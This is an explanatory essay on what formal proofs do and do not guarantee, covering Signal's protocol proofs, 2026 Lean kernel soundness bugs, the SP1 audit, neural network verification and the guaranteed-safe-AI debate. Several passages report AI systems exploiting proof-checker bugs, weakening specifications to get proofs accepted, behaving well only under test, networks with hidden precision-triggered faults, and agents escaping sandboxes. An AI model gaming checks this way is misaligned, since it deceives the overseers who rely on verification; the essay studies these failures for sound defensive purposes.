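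Signal protects a conversation in two stages. A handshake called PQXDH gives both users a shared secret, and the Triple Ratchet then produces a new key for every message. In outline, each key comes from the one before:

next key = F(current key)

The function F is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who steals today's key therefore cannot work out yesterday's, a property known as forward secrecy. But they could compute every later key, so the two phones regularly mix in fresh secret numbers. This makes the conversation private again some time after a theft, a property known as post-compromise security.

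According to anoni.net's 2026 report on the proofs, the attacker in the theorems may control the network and the servers, steal long-term keys, and copy everything that one user's session has stored. But the theorem on recovery after a theft assumes that the attacker does not actively interfere at the next key update. This condition is to some extent unavoidable, because someone who holds all of a user's keys and can replace messages can pose as that user during the update, and then fresh numbers will not help.

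Only some of the theorems cover attackers with quantum computers. The computational theorems cover the handshake together with the Triple Ratchet, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof establishes secrecy against a future quantum attacker, but only for the handshake. Signal recently added a component called SPQR to the ratchet so that conversations could also recover from a theft by an attacker with a quantum computer. The proof for the ratchet shows that adding SPQR leaves the ratchet no weaker than before, but does not show that this recovery works.

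The theorems also assume that an attacker cannot predict the keys, because they do not cover key generation. In 2008, Debian's security team announced that its version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had for almost two years been choosing from only about 32,000 keys of each type and size. An attacker could try them all, so even a perfect protocol would have given no protection. The basic cryptographic functions have specifications here but no proofs, and such functions can contain bugs, as Cryspen's libcrux library has. The model also excludes side channels.

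The theorems also assume that each person uses a single device and that both already have each other's genuine identity keys. They therefore do not cover an impostor at first contact, a problem close to the one Lowe found in Needham and Schroeder's protocol. Signal users can rule this out by comparing keys, and Antipov reports that the app added an automatic check in August 2026. The proofs do not cover that check, group chats, or the feature that hides a sender's identity from the server.

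### Reading the trusted lines

People don't have to read all six million lines of the proof, but they do have to trust the 26,000 lines it rests on. About 18,000 of these define Signal's security goals and the other terms in the theorems, and about 8,000 describe how the processor's instructions behave. Any gap in the attacker model like the one in the WPA2 proof would be in the 18,000 lines of definitions.

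People and AI models wrote these definitions together. Antipov names Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 as the models that helped, and human experts reviewed every specification. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, add that AI agents then audited the work and selected about 1% of the codebase for people to review again. This is a sensible use of scarce experts for proofs, since the kernel checks the rest, but it is riskier for definitions, because an agent that misunderstands a definition may well fail to flag it.

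To test whether the system could recognise insecure code, the team made a separate copy of the code and put back two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago. One caused the program to save an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two users reconnected. For each version, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the code violates one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is much stronger evidence of insecurity than an unfinished attempt to prove the code secure. The results also show that the definitions are strong enough to exclude two mistakes that Signal's programmers made.

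The test used only two bugs, though, and the team knew about both in advance, so it cannot show how the system would do with an unknown kind of attack. The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the current code it covered, according to the *WIRED* report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). This is less surprising than it would be for a typical library, because cryptographers had already studied Signal for years.

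Antipov reports that the project found 15 gaps and errors in a published analysis of the Double Ratchet, the older mechanism on which the Triple Ratchet builds. None was a fault in Signal's code. But experts had written and presumably reviewed that analysis, so the finding supports both Koblitz and Menezes's complaint about unchecked proofs and the case for having a machine check them.

The quantum result is correctly proved, but it depends on a hardness assumption. Signal's handshake gets its protection against quantum computers from Kyber, a scheme based on mathematical structures called lattices, which became the US standard ML-KEM. Such assumptions can turn out to be false. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2022) broke the smallest version of SIKE, a candidate for a US post-quantum standard that did not use lattices, in about an hour on a single processor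 core. Lattice schemes have held up better. Anthropic published a faster quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems in November 2026, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM. In December, the US standards agency NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in its standards. A symbolic proof takes the strength of the encryption as given, so even if somebody broke Kyber completely, the theorem about quantum attackers would still be valid and Lean would still accept it.

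## Errors in the programs that check proofs

Hardly anyone will read the millions of lines of proof about Signal and the fuzz harnesses, so people who accept those theorems rely on the kernels of Lean and Rocq, the programs that check the proofs, to have rejected every invalid step. In 2026, people working with AI systems found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept false statements.

### Why the kernel is small

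Much of a modern formal proof comes from tactics, programs that search for a proof or fill in its routine parts. Tactics have bugs like any other software. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) mentions that Lean's tactic `grind` could treat two equal values as different, and that the kernel rejected a proof `grind` had built on that mistake.

ammkrn, an online guide to Lean's kernel, explains that a tactic has to give the kernel a complete proof in the basic language of the logic. A false theorem can therefore pass only if the kernel itself is at fault, so designers try to keep the kernel small enough for experts to review it and for other people to write their own version.

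Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he explains that Isabelle's kernel contains only a few basic principles, from which its developers built recursive functions and data structures outside the kernel. This work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot create a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build more of these features into their kernels, and Paulson blames one of them for several past soundness bugs in Rocq. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and Paulson recommends the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

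### How one contradiction proves everything

A bug in an obscure part of the kernel can affect theorems on any subject. Suppose a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by −2³¹ gives 0 = −2³¹. The only negative number that Java's absolute-value function can return is −2³¹, so the kernel would also accept a proof of the false claim that the function never returns a negative number.

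Anyone who finds a single contradiction can use it to prove any statement, even without arithmetic. Suppose a statement P and its negation both have proofs, and let Q be any other statement. Because P is true, "P or Q" is true. But P is also false, so Q must be true.

### What the kernel does not check

People read Lean statements as text, which can use notation defined in the same file. A program called the elaborator translates this text into the formulas that the kernel checks. Gunton (2026) notes in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that a bug in the elaborator would not let anyone prove a contradiction, but the kernel might then verify a correct proof of the wrong statement.

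The kernel also accepts any axiom without proof. Lean turns an unfinished proof, which authors mark with `sorry`, into an axiom. The editor still shows its usual check marks beside a later theorem that depends on the unfinished one.

Building a Lean project runs code from that project and everything it imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that malicious code could take over the computer during the build, after which no check run on that machine could be trusted.

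Some verification tools, such as Dafny and Verus, send their claims to an automatic solver and rely on its answer, with no kernel to check it. Fonseca and colleagues found that a crash in a tool could lead to a report of success. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware project in which Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to the design files, while solvers checked that later versions of the circuit matched those files. The kernel could not check those later versions because, in August 2026, no public tool could translate general circuit descriptions into Lean.

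### The flaws found in 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Lean's kernel accepted the proof and, according to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), reported no added axioms.

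In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the bug arose because the kernel omitted a check on one complicated kind of data-type definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean team had a fix within an hour.

The proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The proof exploited both this bug and the one in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

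Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used the company's internal models to search for more faults, and an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two different false proofs. Nanoda rejected both. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes another kernel bug in August, where nanoda also accepted the false proof. The Lean team believed a third checker, lean4lean, did not have this bug.

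In September, the security firm Trail of Bits described a flaw outside the kernel. Lean can save time by running a calculation as compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that, for an extreme input, the compiled version of one text function gave an answer that contradicted the function's logical definition. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor showed its check marks, but the theorem's list of axioms contained an extra entry for the compiled calculation.

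The table combines that account with the release notes, including the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Anyone using an older version should upgrade.

| Version with the fix | Fault | Did nanoda accept a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | A kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | The kernel bug behind the Collatz proof | Yes, in a week-old version |
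| 4.33.0 (10 August) | At least three more soundness bugs | No |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Two kernel bugs, a memory fault in Lean's runtime and errors in an old number library | Yes, for one of the kernel bugs |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | The disagreement Trail of Bits found, in stable versions up to 4.33.1 | Not reported |

### Honest mistakes and deliberate searches

An honest author is very unlikely to run into one of these bugs. Only a program that sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel could trigger the Collatz bug, because the elaborator rejects such definitions in ordinary Lean code. An honest author whose proof used enormous numbers could perhaps have run into the errors in the number library, but those affected only rare cases.

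Someone who searches for a flaw can still find it even if it is unlikely to turn up by accident, as with the one bad input to Java's absolute-value function. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may search for such flaws even if nobody asks it to. The Lean Language Reference therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. De Moura expects more such cases, and Brossard quotes the reason: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

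*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post from September 2026, describes a bet on whether people would notice a flawed proof that Lean accepted. Max, who works on formal methods and security, bet $256 that within a year a flawed AI-written proof would pass Lean's strictest check and go undetected for at least 48 hours despite attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max argues that companies are training models on Lean proofs and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas, who reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, took the other side. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks the tricks are fragile and look odd to anyone who examines the proof with Lean's own tools. Reviewers of the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

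Max seems to have the better side of the bet, mostly for reasons other than kernel bugs. The terms also count a proof whose statement is subtly wrong, a possibility Thomas admits to having thought little about. Models have already produced many such statements, even when no deception was involved. Thomas's argument also depends on experts taking an interest, and they may ignore a proof that some library never crashes, even though a disproof of a famous conjecture would get their attention at once.

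### Defences and what each leaves open

The simplest defence is to list the axioms a theorem uses, which takes one command in Lean. Most proofs should use at most three standard axioms. The list exposes unfinished proofs, extra axioms and compiled calculations, so it would have caught the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It did not help with the Collatz proof, which needed no extra axiom.

A file written to deceive can also add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker guards against this by sending the stored proofs through the kernel again. Some checking services skip this step. *AXLE* (2026) describes one whose fast check is meant for cooperative users, and recommends adding a stricter checker for code from outsiders.

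Lean's comparator also stops an author from quietly changing what a theorem says. Someone trustworthy first writes a file with the theorem's statement and no proof. The comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox (an isolated environment), then checks that the statement and all its definitions match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. These checks do not help if the trusted file is wrong, and according to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, users still have to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The comparator alone would also have accepted the Collatz proof, because the fault was in the kernel it used.

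At the end of July, Paulson did not know of any case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He compared such checkers to a spare car towed on a trailer that turns out not to work when the first car breaks down. The bugs that OpenAI found soon afterwards are good counterexamples, since the independent checker nanoda rejected false proofs that Lean's kernel had accepted. But two checkers do not fail independently if someone designs a proof to get past both. They can also share a mistake, as Lean4lean did when it had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

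Independent checks also help with honest work on important results. After the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, several people repeated the check on their own machines. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) repeated it on a different family of processors, which also makes it less likely that a hardware or compiler fault went unnoticed.

Another approach is to prove that the checker is sound. Since October 2026, Lean has included con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. It therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is contradictory or something goes wrong when the program runs. Con-leche checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds.

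The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. Other checkers can examine the same proof, however. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which contained several of the 2026 faults. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to make both kernels accept a bad proof.

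These checks do not remove the need to trust the logic. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory remains consistent after adding the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible" sets exist. These sets are so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist.

The more immediate problem is that people often don't run the checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, pointed out in November that nobody had tested that code systematically. Size is another obstacle. One Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of using outside checkers does not scale that far.

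### The SP1 audit

SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. It describes each instruction of a RISC-V processor with equations. If the equations allowed a wrong result, someone could produce a convincing proof of something that never happened. In October 2025, its maker Succinct Labs and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 instructions in Lean.

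Gunton found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. Six instructions that load data from memory had unfinished proofs, and four of these also used the wrong specification. Three other instructions had no theorem. One theorem was vacuous because a copying error had given it contradictory conditions, and another had an extra condition that excluded some legitimate inputs.

The project also used four axioms of its own. In two of them, the developers assumed that certain memory checks in the RISC-V model always succeed. This is almost certainly true for SP1, and they assumed it only because Lean could not finish the calculation within its limits. Another, more consequential axiom is that SP1's own memory protection is switched off. With protection on, the equations no longer ensure that every instruction comes from the program SP1 is supposed to be running, so the theorems do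 not cover SP1 in that mode.

Each theorem also covers only one instruction. To conclude that a whole program runs correctly, a reader has to assume that SP1 connects the instructions properly and keeps its memory consistent. The original announcement disclosed these assumptions.

A standard set of RISC-V tests found a bug in JALR, the instruction whose theorem had the extra condition. JALR calculates an address to jump to and should then set the address's last binary digit to zero, but SP1 left out the second step. The theorem assumed that the address was already a multiple of four, so it did not cover the inputs that reveal the mistake. On those inputs SP1 crashes instead of producing a false proof, so an attacker could cause an outage but not forge a result. Succinct fixed the bug in version 6.1.0.

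Running one command per theorem would have revealed the four axioms and the six unfinished proofs. Finding the other faults required comparing the theorems with the RISC-V standard. After the tests exposed the JALR bug, Alex Hicks had an AI agent make this comparison for every theorem, and it found the vacuous theorem and the wrong specifications.

### How much of the risk lies in the checker

None of the 11 gaps in the SP1 proofs came from a kernel bug. Of the 26 bugs in the earlier table, only two were in verification tools, and none was in a proof assistant's kernel. Both samples are small and uneven, but they suggest that the kernel is probably a minor part of the total risk for honestly written proofs.

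Kernel bugs are also comparatively easy to recover from, even though one bug can put every proof in a language in doubt. Once the developers fix the bug, anyone can recheck the old proofs with the new kernel, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. Rechecking won't expose a wrong specification, because the proof will still pass.

An AI system that has a strong incentive to get its proof accepted, and can edit the specification, will usually find it much easier to weaken the theorem than to find a kernel bug. Fixing the statement in advance, as Ma and colleagues did in their training method, prevents this. The checker is then one of the few things left to exploit, so developers who fix the statement have more reason to check proofs with several up-to-date kernels.

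## What can be proved about AI systems

Every proof discussed so far is about a program or protocol that a person or an AI system wrote. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs look right. The code that runs the network only multiplies, adds and applies a few simple functions. A proof that this code is correct would not show whether the network can recognise a pedestrian.

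The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" and "dog", sometimes change their answer after a change to the picture that no person would notice. A network is locally robust at an input x if every input within a distance ε of x gets the same class:

∀x′ (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → class(x′) = class(x))

The distance is often the largest change in any single number, so for a picture no pixel may change by more than ε.

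### Bounding what a network can output

Proving robustness for a network with a single layer takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. At the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5. If each input can change by up to ε, the score falls most when x₁ decreases by ε and x₂ increases by ε, which lowers it by 2ε + 3ε = 5ε. With ε = 0.2 the score is always at least 0.5, so the classifier answers "cat" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. It is robust at (1, 0.5) for every ε below 0.3.

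Larger networks have many layers. Most of these networks follow each layer with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest way to verify such a network is to calculate the lowest and highest value each neuron (each intermediate number) can take, then use those ranges to bound the values in the next layer.

These bounds always contain every possible value, but they are often too wide. Suppose the first layer computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, and the answer is "cat" if u + v is above 1.3. Near the same input, with ε = 0.2, x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. So u lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and v between 0.1 and 0.9. ReLU changes neither, since both are positive. Adding the intervals puts u + v between 1.2 and 2.8, so the verifier cannot rule out "dog". But u + v equals 2x₁, which is never below 1.6, so the answer is always "cat". The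 lower bound of 1.2 is too low because it uses x₂ = 0.3 in u and x₂ = 0.7 in v, although x₂ must have the same value in both.

The excess grows with depth because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. If the network repeats this pair of sums, with constants added so that ReLU never changes a value, the factor by which the intervals are too wide doubles every two layers and reaches 1,024 after 20 layers.

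One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of intervals, which here would give 2x₁ exactly. Another is to split the input range at x₂ = 0.5. The lower bound in each half is then 1.4, which is enough for the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes verifiers that combine such methods and aim to settle every case. But the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

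In their own experiments, they ran each verifier on 100 images, using a network of about 4,800 neurons that reads handwritten digits. Large language models have billions of weights, and this size is one obstacle to proving things about them. Another is that "the same class for every nearby input" describes little of what people want from a chatbot.

### What a robustness theorem leaves out

A network can be robust without being accurate. For example, a network that labels every input "cat" is perfectly robust. If a network classifies a particular 7 as a 1, a robustness theorem for that image guarantees that it will also classify all the nearby images as 1s.

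The nearby images may not be the ones that matter. If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε is 0.1, the theorem covers a faint haze over the picture but not the same digit moved one pixel to the left, because that changes some pixels from black to white. Each theorem also concerns only one starting image. Someone who verifies 100 test images has 100 theorems and must still use statistics to estimate how many future images would pass.

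Theorems about AI systems are usually about real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1 either way. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and the order can vary with the software and hardware, and even from run to run.

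Good verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds on the exact real-number result are correct. Szász and colleagues proved that these bounds are not guaranteed to hold for what the deployed network computes. To show that the difference matters, they hid components in the digit classifier that change its answers depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One altered network got 98.11% of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics processor, got 0.11% right when it handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten.

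All eight verifiers they tried caught the second of these networks, but none reliably caught the first. All eight also failed on a network designed to react to a rare order of addition. Szász and colleagues describe two earlier attacks from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the verifiers' optimisation software, and Jia and Rinard relied on a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

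The danger is greatest when an untrusted party supplies the network and knows how the customer will run it. In an honestly trained network, rounding errors should usually be far smaller than the margin between classes, though Szász and colleagues cite work in which reordering a network's sums was enough to produce wrong answers. The network with the rare trigger never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tested, so that result shows a gap in the verifiers more than a practical threat.

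If the deployed network always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can close the gap by following that order and using the same rounding rules. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for another kind of certificate, which uses a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The factor 5 in the single-layer example was such a limit.

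### A guarantee about effects on the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something much more ambitious. They want advanced AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world, at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Such a guarantee has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
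- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, with either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose a neural network controls a refrigerator for vaccines, which must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Every hour the network reads the difference d between the actual temperature and 5 °C, and chooses a correction u(d). The weather and the door add a disturbance w. The world model is

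d_next = d + u(d) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.5

and the specification is that |d| ≤ 3 at every reading. The verifier then has to prove one fact about the network, that |d + u(d)| ≤ 2.5 whenever |d| ≤ 3. The disturbance adds at most 0.5, so a refrigerator that starts in the permitted range will still be in it an hour later. By induction, it stays there forever. The network has only one input, so a verifier could probably prove this by splitting the range from −3 to 3 into small intervals.

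The weak point is the limit on w, which may not hold if somebody leaves the door open. The model also ignores the temperature between readings. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include such uncertainty. They say that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, the guarantee holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the door stays open for one hour in 10,000, or about once in 14 months, that lower bound is only about 42% for a whole year.

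People are harder to model than simple objects such as doors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without predicting what they will do, and requiring the proof to hold in every case. This is sound but can be very restrictive. For example, a self-driving car that must be safe whatever nearby pedestrians do may be unable to start moving.

### Objections about physics and harm

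Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees of this kind will not arrive in the near term. Proofs are about symbols, and no engineered physical system comes with a proof that it will do no harm. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but it covered faults within the software, not whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

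Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a success for theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern failure rate is below 0.4% per decade. Dickson replies that structural engineers produce estimates, which nobody treats as guarantees.

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. A proof that it can never make anything harmful would need a model of what any DNA sequence could do to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about the body's starting state, and a scan of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

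Harm is hard to define. Dickson asks whether a genuine photograph counts as misinformation when somebody posts it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but point out that a verifier would then need a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs.

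The last objection applies even to a perfect proof. The owner of a DNA machine cannot easily tell whether it matches the machine in the proof, down to the wiring, and someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to tell. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats the match between the verified model and the real system as one factor in how good a proof is as evidence.

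### The defenders' replies

One reader of Dickson's post replied that Dickson argues against a stronger claim than the post's opponents made. The opponents' examples include a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower guarantee than being unable to make anything harmful. A proof about a fixed list of sequences is far more realistic because it is mostly a proof about software. But it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and new viruses are one of the threats that worry Dickson.

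Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark had argued for provably safe systems, replied that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, rather than having to verify arbitrary ones. He also thought that physicists already know all the laws that matter in everyday conditions, and that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce.

Omohundro was right about the effort proofs require, at least for software. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proving, but doubted that it would help enough with modeling and specifying the physical world. The proofs about Signal and the fuzz harnesses do not settle that question, because people can write down a complete model of a processor's instructions but not of a human body. Knowing the laws of physics does not help much if nobody can carry out the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a molecule's toxicity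 depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

They have two further answers to the complaint that the world is too complex. First, they argue that an AI that can carry out elaborate, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no person can check. Second, they argue that every approach to safety assumes something about the world, and a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write models down, but an inaccurate model is still unsafe to rely on.

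In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological proposals would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. The two sides disagree less about verified software than they appear to. In the discussion after Dickson's post, Omohundro described the focus as protecting software, hardware and other infrastructure against AI attacks. But Omohundro also planned to require untrusted AI systems to supply proofs with their designs, and eventually to run all AI systems under a single proven infrastructure.

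### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of the proposal has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed and first directed. It originally aimed to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams would develop methods for such guarantees. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

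In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan had wrongly assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

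Nora Ammann then took over as director. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for specialised AI into open-source tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

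ARIA's reasons concern politics and the speed of AI progress, so the change does not show that the original idea was unworkable. The programme's main effort is now in the area where Dickson expected proofs to be useful. Some of the theoretical work continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on certifying AI agents and on supermartingales, which extend the kind of argument used for the refrigerator to systems that involve chance.

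The revised plan also discusses two of the critics' concerns. Ammann expects that people will need to examine specifications and assumptions especially carefully once AI systems produce the proofs. Ammann also lists an open problem: how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in front of them.

### Code that an AI wrote

A proof about an ordinary program is equally strong whether a person or an AI wrote the program. The proofs that Anthropic published in October 2026 are about ordinary programs written by an AI. People can rely on such a proof without knowing anything about the AI's motives or abilities, but someone has to check the specification, especially if the AI wrote that too.

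Testing such a program is also straightforward, but the tests cover only the inputs tried. This matters more when the programmer is an AI that can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Dalrymple told ARIA that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to exploit this way, because the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases.

A proof that a program does its job does not show that the program is harmless to everything it interacts with. People can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but they would need a model of somebody else's database, including its unknown bugs, to prove that the program's normal requests never trigger one of them.

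### Software that surrounds an AI

People can also prove things about the software that limits what an AI can do. The vaccine refrigerator does not need a verified network if another program checks every correction:

```
u = network(d)
if abs(d + u) > 2.5:
    u = -d
```

If the network proposes an unsafe correction, the last line replaces it with one that aims for exactly 5 °C. So |d + u| is never above 2.5, and the earlier proof works for any network, provided the sensor is accurate and the equipment can deliver the correction.

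That argument is correct for real numbers but not for floating-point numbers. A network can output "not a number", the value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than comparison with this value is false, so the override would not act. An attempt to prove the claim using the actual rules of floating-point arithmetic would fail at this step and reveal the mistake.

The same principle applies to a sandbox for an AI agent. If a proof covers everything the agent could try, it also holds for a much more capable agent. Test results carry over less well, because a sandbox that today's agent failed to escape may not contain a more capable one. The proof still requires an accurate model of the sandbox, which the builders lacked in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. A proof that an agent can communicate only with one engineer does not limit what the agent might persuade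 that engineer to do.

Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which components verified by such proofs, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries people.

### The AI's own behaviour

Proofs about what an AI itself will do are the hardest to get, and so far they cover small networks and narrow properties, such as robustness to small changes in one image. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automatic method that extracts the algorithm a trained network has learned and writes it as a Python program, which people can then verify. In what he calls a toy example, the network had learned to add numbers, and the proof covered all numbers instead of only those in the training data. The proof is about the extracted program, so it helps only if people run that program in place of the network.

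The main evidence about a large language model's behaviour therefore comes from testing, which Dalrymple and colleagues think is not enough. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They add that a model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

Statistical results depend on the conditions of the test too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is a little generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have about a 37% chance of completing the distance without a failure. They also note that the estimate may no longer hold once other drivers get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively.

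A proof about the car would have the same problem if its world model assumed polite drivers. But the assumption would be written down, so somebody could notice when it stopped being true. Testing has the advantage of using real roads, where other drivers may do things nobody thought to put in a model.

Retraining a network changes its weights, so a proof about the old weights no longer applies, and test results for the old version become a less reliable guide to the new one. The proof about the refrigerator's override still holds because it doesn't depend on the weights.

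## Why people trust a proof further than it reaches

Suppose a manufacturer sells the vaccine refrigerator with the slogan "mathematically proved safe". A hospital buyer might reason like this:

1. The theorem is certain.
2. The theorem is about this refrigerator.
3. So this refrigerator is certainly safe.

The first line is true for practical purposes if a good proof checker has accepted the proof. The second is false. The theorem is about an equation that assumes the weather and the door never shift the temperature by more than half a degree in an hour, and the only way to know whether that is true of a refrigerator in a busy ward is to measure it. The word "safe" also means different things in the proof and the slogan. The engineers proved that every hourly reading stays between 2 and 8 °C, while the buyer wants vaccines that still work.

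### Claims about mathematics and claims about the world

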